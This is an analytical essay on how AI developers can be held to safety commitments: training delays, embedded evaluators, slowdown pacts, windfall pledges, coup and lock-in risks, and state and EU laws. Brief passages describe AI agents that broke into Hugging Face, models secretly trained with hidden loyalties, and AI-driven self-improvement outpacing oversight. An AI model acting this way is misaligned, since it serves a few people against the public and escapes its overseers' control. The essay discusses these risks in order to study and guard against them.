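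Anthropic's delay in training its next model is more impressive, because no single failure seems to have forced it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company postponed the training from November to January and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also paused general release of new frontier models. Dario Amodei said no safety incident had led to the delay, and that it would last longer if he wasn't satisfied in January. However, he had named the Hugging Face break-in in September as one of two things that convinced him the industry should slow down.

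Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move something. But only Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. It had also launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November. Delaying a training run doesn't reduce a company's sales until the date its next model would have been ready, so the cost of this delay may not be clear until 2027.

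Tech Trenches also describes a larger sacrifice. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is his own estimate, but if it is roughly right, Anthropic gave up something valuable months before the break-in at Hugging Face. We wouldn't have expected that from the simple example.

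### How much difference do 14 days make?

On 30 November, Amodei announced another limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Amodei recommended that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days.

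Suppose Anthropic trains such a model every 60 days, and each one makes research 20% faster than the one before. Without a wait, the company does 60 × 1.2 = 72 days' worth of research in that time, measured at the old model's pace. With the 14-day wait, it does 14 + 46 × 1.2 = 69.2 days' worth, about 4% less. With a 60-day wait, it does 60 days' worth, 17% less. These speeds are invented, but with any similar numbers the voluntary limit slows research only slightly, and a wait of the recommended length slows it several times as much.

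The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he ought to stop the car. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step, and it may be useful as one, because staff can find out whether the rule is workable before they have more to lose from a longer wait. But safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies.

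### What an embedded evaluator can see

Outsiders working inside the company could check such rules. In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. A month later, six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks or incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these redactions publicly without revealing the redacted content.

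Of the actions in the table, this one helps most in checking the others. An evaluator who sees the training schedule can tell whether a run has been delayed, and could notice researchers using a new model on day three of a 14-day wait. But METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation, and CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls the original pledge excellent but thinks neither company has given evaluators everything the pledge implied, because both have trade secrets to protect.

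### What Amodei told the public and what Anthropic told investors

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry must improve its models more slowly so that safety work has time to keep up. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He proposed embedded evaluators, limits agreed among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, since the other two steps need rivals and governments to take part.

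Six weeks later, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of rivals that accept fewer limits, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. On that reading, Anthropic told investors it needed the same AI-driven progress that the essay had described as becoming dangerously fast.

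The two documents are compatible, because Amodei never promised in the essay that Anthropic would slow down much alone. thezvi's reading that it won't slow down alone is slightly too strong, because the prospectus also mentions the delayed training run. Companies also list even unlikely risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show what Anthropic expects.

On the day of the listing, Amodei went further than either document. In a statement quoted by Hindustan Times, he said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure". The promise doesn't depend on what rivals do. But it leaves Anthropic to decide how much confidence is necessary, and a company under pressure can lower that standard without breaking its promise,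 perhaps without noticing.

### Why promises that depend on rivals can fail together

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, in practice any that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it contains the risk as well as they do. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

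These promises may matter soon. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. That figure is uncomfortably close to the policy's measure, though not quite the same, because it compares progress with and without AI today.

Both promises are reasonable, since Anthropic can wait without letting a more careless company overtake it if it is far ahead, and has no excuse for being careless if everyone else is careful. But neither covers the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. TechCentral.ie notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long, and that models anyone can download are only about four months behind on average.

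A small example shows how such promises can fail even when every developer would prefer to slow down. Suppose a slowdown works only if everyone joins, and each developer values the outcomes like this:

| | All rivals slow down | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This developer slows down | 10 | 0 |
| This developer races | 8 | 5 |

If q is the chance that all its rivals slow down, a developer expects a payoff of 10q from slowing down and 8q + 5(1 − q) from racing. Slowing down is better only when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Suppose each of five developers is 90% sure that each rival will slow down, independently of the others. The chance that all four rivals slow down is then 0.9^4, or about 66%, so every developer races. They each get 5 instead of the 10 they would have got by all slowing down. Even if each had promised to slow down as soon as the others did, none would have broken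 its promise by racing.

Better information would help in this example. If evaluators made each developer 95% sure that each rival would slow down, the chance that all four rivals slow down would rise to 81%, and all five developers would slow down. This is a good argument for beginning with embedded evaluators, as Amodei does. But if racing while the others wait were worth 12 instead of 8, each developer would do better by racing no matter what the others did, and only an enforceable penalty would change that.

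Real developers also disagree about what slowing down means. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported Amodei's essay in September. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A company could do that while its internal models improved as fast as ever, which is the danger that worries Amodei most. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Alberto expects the proposal to fail. Even willing American companies may need their government's help, since some agreements among competitors to limit progress could be illegal.

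Conditional promises can also lower safety standards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and the same release would mean Anthropic no longer had to match its competitors' caution. One careless developer could therefore weaken the commitments of both companies, and each could then cite the other to justify its lower standards.

The case for waiting on rivals assumes that one company's restraint changes little, which is less certain when that company leads. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field. A leader that slowed down would then presumably take some pressure off its followers. Amodei also argues that good practices spread because people who choose Anthropic for its safety record tell the companies they turned down. OpenAI and Google DeepMind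 did adopt similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's in 2023, and Altman quickly matched the pledge on evaluators. These examples suggest that a company can make its rivals more careful, at least when that takes little sacrifice, but they don't show that rivals would follow Anthropic into a long pause. Holding back a leading model for half a year would be a much larger sacrifice.

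## What happens if the project succeeds?

Promises to slow down or hold back a model concern what a developer will do if something goes wrong. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long asked his field to consider what happens if it succeeds. The textbook he and Peter Norvig published in 1995 has a section called "What if we do succeed?", and in *Human Compatible* (2019) he argued that AI researchers had given the question far too little thought. Russell meant success at building machines more capable than people. Founders can also ask who will control the result if their own project achieves what they hope for.

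What happens depends on the kind of success. A project might dominate its market, as Google has dominated web search for two decades. It might build AI that does most of the work of AI research, so that its models improve with little human help. Or it might gain a decisive political or military advantage, meaning that no opponent, including a government, could stop it or whoever controlled it. One kind of success can lead to the next but doesn't have to, and Google's dominance of search has not given it military power.

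The ten people's founding documents would name a chief executive, divide the shares and explain how stockholders elect directors. Documents like these leave bigger gaps as success grows:

| | Who directs the systems? | Who shares the gains? | Who can remove those in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial dominance | Managers, within the law | Owners; usually blank for everyone else | The board and stockholders, unless founders hold the votes |
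| AI that does most AI research | Usually blank | Owners; usually blank for everyone else | The board, if it finds out in time |
| Decisive political or military advantage | Usually blank | Usually blank | Usually blank |

A model that does research inside the company may never be released, so a rule about approving releases doesn't cover it. The last row is blank partly because founding documents depend on courts to enforce them. If a project could ignore a court, even a well-drafted clause about removing its chief executive would have little effect.

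### Stepping aside for a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

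The clause was meant to prevent a race in the final stage of development. Two developers who are nearly level may both skip safety tests to finish first. If the one behind joins the leader, the leader can take its time. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause and the cap on investors' profits as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

The trigger would be hard to apply. Suppose two careful rivals each have a 40% chance of building AGI within two years, independently of each other. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, but neither has a better-than-even chance, so OpenAI could go on competing with both. OpenAI itself would also judge its rivals' values and progress, when admitting that a rival was ahead could cost its staff and investors a lot of money. It isn't clear that anyone else could make it act. The Charter describes OpenAI's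 primary fiduciary duty as one to humanity, but that gives no particular person a right to sue.

Keeping the promise might lead to a lawsuit. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI down, in breach of the main US antitrust law. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. A developer that openly stopped competing with its closest rival would risk a similar claim.

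*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, set out five principles for OpenAI and left out the Charter's promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the promise, although Altman did not expressly withdraw it and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman now expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This is vaguer than the old promise, but unlike that promise it also covers danger that appears while OpenAI is in the lead.

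### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

A contract is easier to enforce than a charter because the other party can sue, but the parties can agree to change it. For years, Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI declared it had reached AGI. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* cites a report that the 2023 contract tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit.

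The companies ended this arrangement in two steps, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). In October 2025 Microsoft secured its rights until 2032, and in April 2026 the two companies removed AGI from the contract. OpenAI will now share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a limit, whatever its models can do. Both companies had good reasons. Microsoft no longer had to fear losing its licence over a disputed definition, and OpenAI became free to sell through other cloud providers. Members of the public, who weren't party to the contract, might have preferred that no single company keep special rights to AGI.

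About four months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, and that no contract depended on this any more. Tech Trenches objects that the launch materials did not show how Astra met the Charter's definition of AGI. Under the old contract, someone would have had to decide whether it did.

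### The Windfall Clause

O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI developers sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become enormous. What a company owes depends on its yearly profit before tax as a share of world economic output, and the rates work like income tax brackets. The researchers illustrated them with a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

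| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Amount | Rate | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| From 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away about 9.8% of its profit. In a fourth bracket, it would give away 50% of any profit above a tenth of world output, but the researchers found it hard to imagine a company earning that much. When they wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything.

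Anthropic would owe nothing today. thezvi reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, which is roughly $7 billion a year at that quarter's revenue. World output is now about $120 trillion, so Anthropic's profit would have to grow about sixteenfold before it owed anything.

A young company can promise large payments at little cost because they are unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. With future payments discounted by 10% a year, that promise would have cost about $650 million in 2019. If the company instead waited until it had a 50% chance of success and the first payment was only five years away, the same formula would put the cost at about $1.4 trillion. That is more than 2,000 times as much, and a board would probably not agree to it.

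In principle, a signed clause would be hard to escape. The charities or funds due to receive the money would be parties to the contract and could sue. The contract could cover subsidiaries, so the company couldn't avoid paying by moving profits to them. Nor could it lawfully pay the money out as dividends first. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect an American court to judge the promise by its expected cost at signing. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but that didn't make the original grant excessive.

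The researchers are less confident that the clause could be enforced against a company powerful enough to bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They also worry that investors would prefer rivals that hadn't signed, which would put the more public-spirited companies at a disadvantage. Paying in shares might reduce that problem. They recommend further study of the clause but are not very confident that companies should adopt it.

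### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic has promised shares instead of a part of its profits. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026) reports that it will put 5% of its shares into a fund that could donate to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, and support work on AI's effects on jobs. That stake was worth about $75 billion at the offer price, so the fund could start giving without waiting for a historic profit. In October the plan still needed stockholders' approval and Anthropic had not finished the fund's rules, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

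If the board agrees, the fund will receive another 2% of the shares for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic had not yet disclosed. The fund's final stake depends on how Anthropic counts the increases. If the company's value grows tenfold and each step is half of the baseline, the company passes 18 steps and the fund could end up with 41% of the shares. If each step is instead 50% on top of the previous one, the same growth passes only five steps and the fund could end up with 15%. If the board refuses every time, the fund stays at 5%.

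Outsiders would struggle to enforce any of this. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so if it broke its promise, the injured party would be its own subsidiary. Stockholders could sue, but they would own a larger share of the company if it gave less away.

The seven founders have also pledged to donate 80% of their shares. At the opening price on the first day of trading, that 80% was worth about $150 billion, and the fund's 5% of the company was worth about $100 billion. The fund, the founders' donations and a programme that matches employees' donations are together supposed to direct roughly a fifth of the company to public purposes. Whether a charity could enforce the founders' pledges depends on what they signed. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast the Giving Pledge, a non-binding promise by billionaires to donate more than half of their wealth, with the Founders Pledge, which binds entrepreneurs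 to give away part of what they receive when they sell their shares. Unless Anthropic's founders have signed something like the Founders Pledge, a charity could not sue them for breaking their promise, though it could embarrass them.

Elon Musk suggested that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public, and said he would give one SpaceX share to every child in America next year. The United States has about 73 million children, so he would give away roughly 1% of the 6.42 billion shares he held in June. He described it as the first of many such gifts.

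These donations don't change who is in charge. thezvi explains that the fund's shares carry no votes until it sells them, and the founders keep their special voting share however much of their ordinary stock they give away. It makes sense to stop executives from using charitable shares to outvote other stockholders, but people who receive money from the fund won't gain any say over Anthropic's models.

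Altman's plan for OpenAI has a similar gap. According to Euronews, he has compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wants to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that he proposes broad access to AI but not a variety of competing providers. Access to OpenAI's models doesn't let users remove the people who decide what those models will do.

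### AI that obeys a few people

A share of the profits would mean little if a few people could use the project's systems to take over the country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this risk in *AI-enabled coups*, focusing on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyber attack. In their summary, they name leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and they think one could happen even in established democracies.

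Every ruler so far, even a dictator, has needed soldiers to carry out orders and officials to run the government, and these people could refuse. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each of whom would cooperate with probability 99%, independently of the others. The chance that they all cooperate is 0.99^1000, or less than one in 20,000. If AI does the work of all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90%. Real plotters don't need everybody, and people often wait to see what others do before deciding, but the example shows why plotters have a better chance when they need fewer accomplices.

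Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this limit. An institution's leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could secretly train a model to serve their own interests while everyone else believes it is neutral. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to gain power before others have comparable ones.

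Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects write and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

A young project of ten people can easily agree that no model may help anyone, including their own chief executive, take power illegally, because none of them yet has a reason to object. Sharing the strongest systems is harder, because every additional party with access could misuse them or let somebody steal them. Buying models from several suppliers may protect better against secret loyalties than against ordinary mistakes. Models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, as Kim, Garg and colleagues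 found, but two companies are unlikely to have planted the same loyalty in their models.

### Could a winner make its values permanent?

Past dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, when his heirs quarrelled, or when the people who served them stopped believing in the cause. In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these causes. Nobody has to plan the lock-in in Arthur's model of competing technologies, but this kind would probably be deliberate. The argument has four main premises:

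1. Digital storage can preserve a detailed description of someone's values, or even a whole AI system able to interpret them in new situations, without gradual decay.
2. AI systems can do all the work of an institution that pursues those values, and the institution can check them against the stored originals to catch any change.
3. If the institution has overwhelming economic and military power, no rival can overthrow it.
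4. It can survive natural disasters by keeping copies of itself in many places.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They claim that this is technically possible, not that it is likely.

The first premise is the easiest to defend. Suppose an institution keeps 21 copies of its founding values, each with a 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year, and every year it restores damaged copies to match the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least 11 copies fail in the same year, and the chance of that is about 3 in 10^17. But this assumes the copies fail independently. If they share a flaw that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting all of them, the values have about a 37% chance of surviving a million years, and adding copies doesn't help.

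To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the institution would have to keep its yearly risk of failure from all causes below about one in ten million. There is no evidence that anything so complicated can be that reliable, although nobody has tried to build such an institution with AGI. The second premise also requires somebody to make AI systems hold exactly the values they are given. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that developers can't yet do this.

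An institution of this kind might use its power well, for instance by preventing nuclear war. But even founders with good intentions could be wrong about what people will need in a thousand years. If they made their values permanent, nobody could correct the mistake. This is the same problem as writing three signatures and an outside panel into a young project's charter, but far worse.

### Losing influence without a coup

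"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that people could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them.

The second premise is that AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly all these roles. The third is that companies and countries will use it even if they have doubts, because those that refuse will fall behind. If these premises are true, people will lose influence as others stop needing their cooperation. They may keep the right to vote and to strike, but voting and striking will achieve less. Suppose a government collects 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If half the workers strike,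 it loses 40% of its revenue. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and wages supply only 10%, the government loses 5% of its revenue from the same strike.

The last premise is that losses in one area make losses in others more likely. Companies that earn most of their money from AI can pay for campaigns for laws that suit them, and AI-written news and entertainment may make those laws seem natural. By the time most people want to change course, they may no longer be able to. Kulveit and his co-authors conclude that the loss could be permanent even if nobody intended it.

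Countries that depend on oil income are a partial comparison, because their governments need little tax from citizens and many are undemocratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government saves much of the oil income for future generations in a fund that O'Keefe and colleagues put at over $1 trillion. This suggests that a windfall does less damage if the people who will share it already have power when it arrives. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a sovereign wealth fund for the United States, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). If Congress created such a fund, the public's share would not depend on a company's board.

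### What could still hold a winner back?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind these arguments. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they treat inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to change how they work as separate steps. The last step is slow. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric power, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too. They also distinguish capability from power. A very capable system controls nothing until people give it access, and they expect many future jobs to consist of supervising AI. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict AI to a few trusted developers, because such restrictions would concentrate power.

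Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive for hospitals and tax offices, but less so for AI developers, who can use their own models without having to convince customers or regulators. AI that does most AI research could arrive quickly even if most of the economy changes slowly, as Claude's growing role in Anthropic's research suggests. They could reply that a laboratory with very capable models doesn't run an army or a ministry. They disagree with Davidson and colleagues mainly about how much a few people could do with such models before other institutions adopt them.

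Jedlička expects people to organise against gradual disempowerment, and cites past conflicts over new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths, so people could lose influence in one without losing it in the others. People may even act before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI.

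This is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which billions of people watch passively. But Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had only a brief effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed scripts. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much, a strike would cost the studios far less. His objection is therefore stronger against the early stages of gradual disempowerment than against later ones. Both sides could agree that people will resist but disagree about whether they will do so while others still need their cooperation.

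Rivals and governments may also stop a winner, and courts already restrain powerful institutions. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that the US Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic with a supply-chain designation. Two attorneys general made OpenAI keep its nonprofit in control. However, a ruling that protects competition could also prolong a dangerous race. If the consumers win the antitrust case that Stan describes, developers may be less willing to agree on a slowdown.

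These checks take time, and the winner might use that time to get further ahead. California investigated OpenAI's restructuring for about a year and a half. If automated research made a company ten times as fast, it could make fifteen years' worth of progress at today's pace during an investigation of that length. At twice the pace, which is close to METR's November estimate for Anthropic, it would make three years' worth. A company's lead over its rivals could also grow from four months to more than three years if it worked ten times as fast for four months and they didn't speed up. People who expect rivals and courts to keep control usually assume that progress will stay closer to twice today's pace than to ten times, or that competitors will speed up too.

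A government could also end a company's dominance by taking over the project, but Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the most likely plotters. So founders who rely on the government to remove a dangerous chief executive should also ask who could remove the official who replaces her.

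## Can rules be designed to tighten as power grows?

Founders who fear both a future chief executive and the official who might replace her want a rule that neither can weaken. But the founders may write a bad rule, so their successors should be able to correct it easily. These aims conflict because a chief executive who wants to be free of a rule will call it a mistake, sometimes correctly.

### Binding oneself and binding others

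In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster examined how people protect themselves from their own later choices. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In Elster's terms, Ulysses bound himself by making one decision to increase the chance that he would carry out a later one. Elster thought a constitution could bind a society in a similar way.

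By the time he wrote *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Jon Elster doubted that a society can bind itself with a constitution as Ulysses bound himself to the mast. People who write constitutions mostly want to bind others, such as their opponents or the next generation, and a society has nobody outside it to enforce its rules. Both doubts apply to the ten-person project. If the chief executive keeps enough votes to repeal a rule about second signatures, she hasn't bound herself. If she gives up those votes, the rule will mostly bind people who had no part in writing it, and they have a better claim to revise it than Ulysses had to be untied.

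Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied more than 900 national constitutions for *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) and found that the typical constitution since 1789 lasted about 19 years. Constitutions lasted longer if more groups had helped make them, if they were more detailed, and if they were easier to amend, up to a point. People who can adjust a rule have less reason to throw it out. These are correlations, though, and a long-lived constitution can still be a bad one.

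A project can make a rule easier to tighten than to loosen. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. A board could likewise add a safeguard with one vote but remove it only with two votes a year apart. Say there is a 20% chance each year that the board will want to drop the second signature to meet a launch deadline. The rule has a 33% chance of surviving five years if one vote can remove it (0.8^5), and an 87% chance if the board has to want it gone two years in a row. A board that has found a real fault in the rule will still want to change it a year later, so the second vote only delays the change.

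However, a year is a long time to keep a faulty rule when new models appear every two months. The calculation also assumes that the temptation comes and goes. A board with computing bills to pay until 2045 may be under the same pressure every year. The second vote would then add little, and the project would need the consent of somebody who doesn't share the pressure.

### Mission locks in ordinary companies

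Danish companies have the longest experience with such outsiders, because charitable foundations control several of the largest, including Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. In "Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners" (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned firms in Denmark replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other firms. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 of these firms from 2003 to 2008 and found that they did better financially when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management, which is a reason to worry about the shared directors at OpenAI.

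A foundation can also overrule the board of a very large company. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which had about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but 77% of the votes, demanded a bigger change of directors than the board would accept. Seven directors left, and the foundation's chairman became the company's chairman. But the foundation used its power to make the company more competitive rather than more careful, because it thought the company had responded too slowly to competition in the American market for weight-loss drugs.

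The evidence on founders' control is less favourable. Many technology companies have dual-class shares, which give founders more votes per share than other investors. In "The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock" (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued that the benefits of this control tend to shrink over time and its costs tend to grow. Suppose a founder's control now reduces his company's value by $10 billion but is worth $500 million to him personally. If he owns 10% of the company, keeping control loses him $1 billion, so he would be better off giving it up. If he has sold most of his shares and owns 1%, it loses him only $100 million, so he is better off keeping it. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that dual-class shares expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders independent of the founder vote to extend them.

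Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American dual-class companies with similar companies with one class of shares. Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly at first, but this premium disappeared roughly six to nine years after listing. Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in 2018 on 157 dual-class listings, of which 71 had an expiry provision. Seven or more years after listing, the companies without one traded at a significant discount to those with one. Founders choose whether to include an expiry provision, so the discount may arise because better-run companies are more willing to accept one.

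Very few public benefit corporations have been publicly traded long enough to study. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon (2021) read the purpose statements of the most economically important ones and found most of them too vague to have much legal force. A founder who wants this corporate form to restrain her successors should therefore include a commitment in the purpose statement that a court could check.

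These studies measure survival, profit and share prices, not whether a company held back a dangerous product. A safety rule that worked might well lower the share price. The samples also include almost no companies whose revenue grew more than tenfold in a year, as Anthropic's did. The studies are most useful on narrower questions. For example, they show that a foundation can stay in control for decades and that founders often keep control after it stops being useful.

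### How legal duties grow with a developer

Legislators can write rules that tighten automatically, by attaching duties to a developer's size. The European Union's AI Act looks at the computation used in training, while the laws of California, New York and Illinois also look at revenue. If the ten people's project grew quickly and sold its models in all four places, its main duties would begin like this:

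| Date and size | Duties that begin |
|---|---|
| 2027: a training run of 5 × 10^24 operations, revenue of $20 million | EU: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| 2028: a run of 3 × 10^25 operations, revenue of $100 million | EU: notice to the European Commission, tests for severe risks, steps to reduce them, reports of serious incidents and stronger security |
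| 2029: a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, revenue of $300 million | Three states: a public report with each new model, reports of critical safety incidents, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| 2030: revenue of $600 million | Nothing new yet, because the states count the previous calendar year's revenue |
| 1 January 2031 | Three states: a published safety framework that the developer must follow, and summaries of its risk assessments, including those of internal use. New York and Illinois: a disclosure statement and a payment |
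| 1 April 2031 | Illinois: a yearly independent audit |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to society. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It can then try to show that its model does not pose this risk. In AGORA's copy of the California law, the threshold is 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning.

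New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower duties start the same day, and its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The 90 days that the imaginary developer has before the audit duty applies come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official version that predates the final law.

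The three state laws use nearly the same definitions, but they differ on deadlines. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and the engrossed Illinois text allow 72 hours. All three shorten this to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

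The order in which a developer grows also matters. A developer with $2 billion in annual revenue would have none of these state duties if it never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. One that trained far larger models but sold nothing would not have to publish a framework or pay for an audit. This second gap is more worrying, because a well-funded laboratory could build very capable models for its own research before it had any revenue.

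Even a developer that exceeds every threshold keeps much of its freedom under the state laws. It writes its own framework and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. The Illinois auditor checks compliance but can't halt a release. The EU goes further. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

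The maximum penalties also differ in whether they grow with a company's revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 24 minutes. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For the same company, 3% would be nearly $2 billion. New York's maximum penalties were once ten times as high, but legislators cut them when they brought the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

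### Why thresholds go out of date

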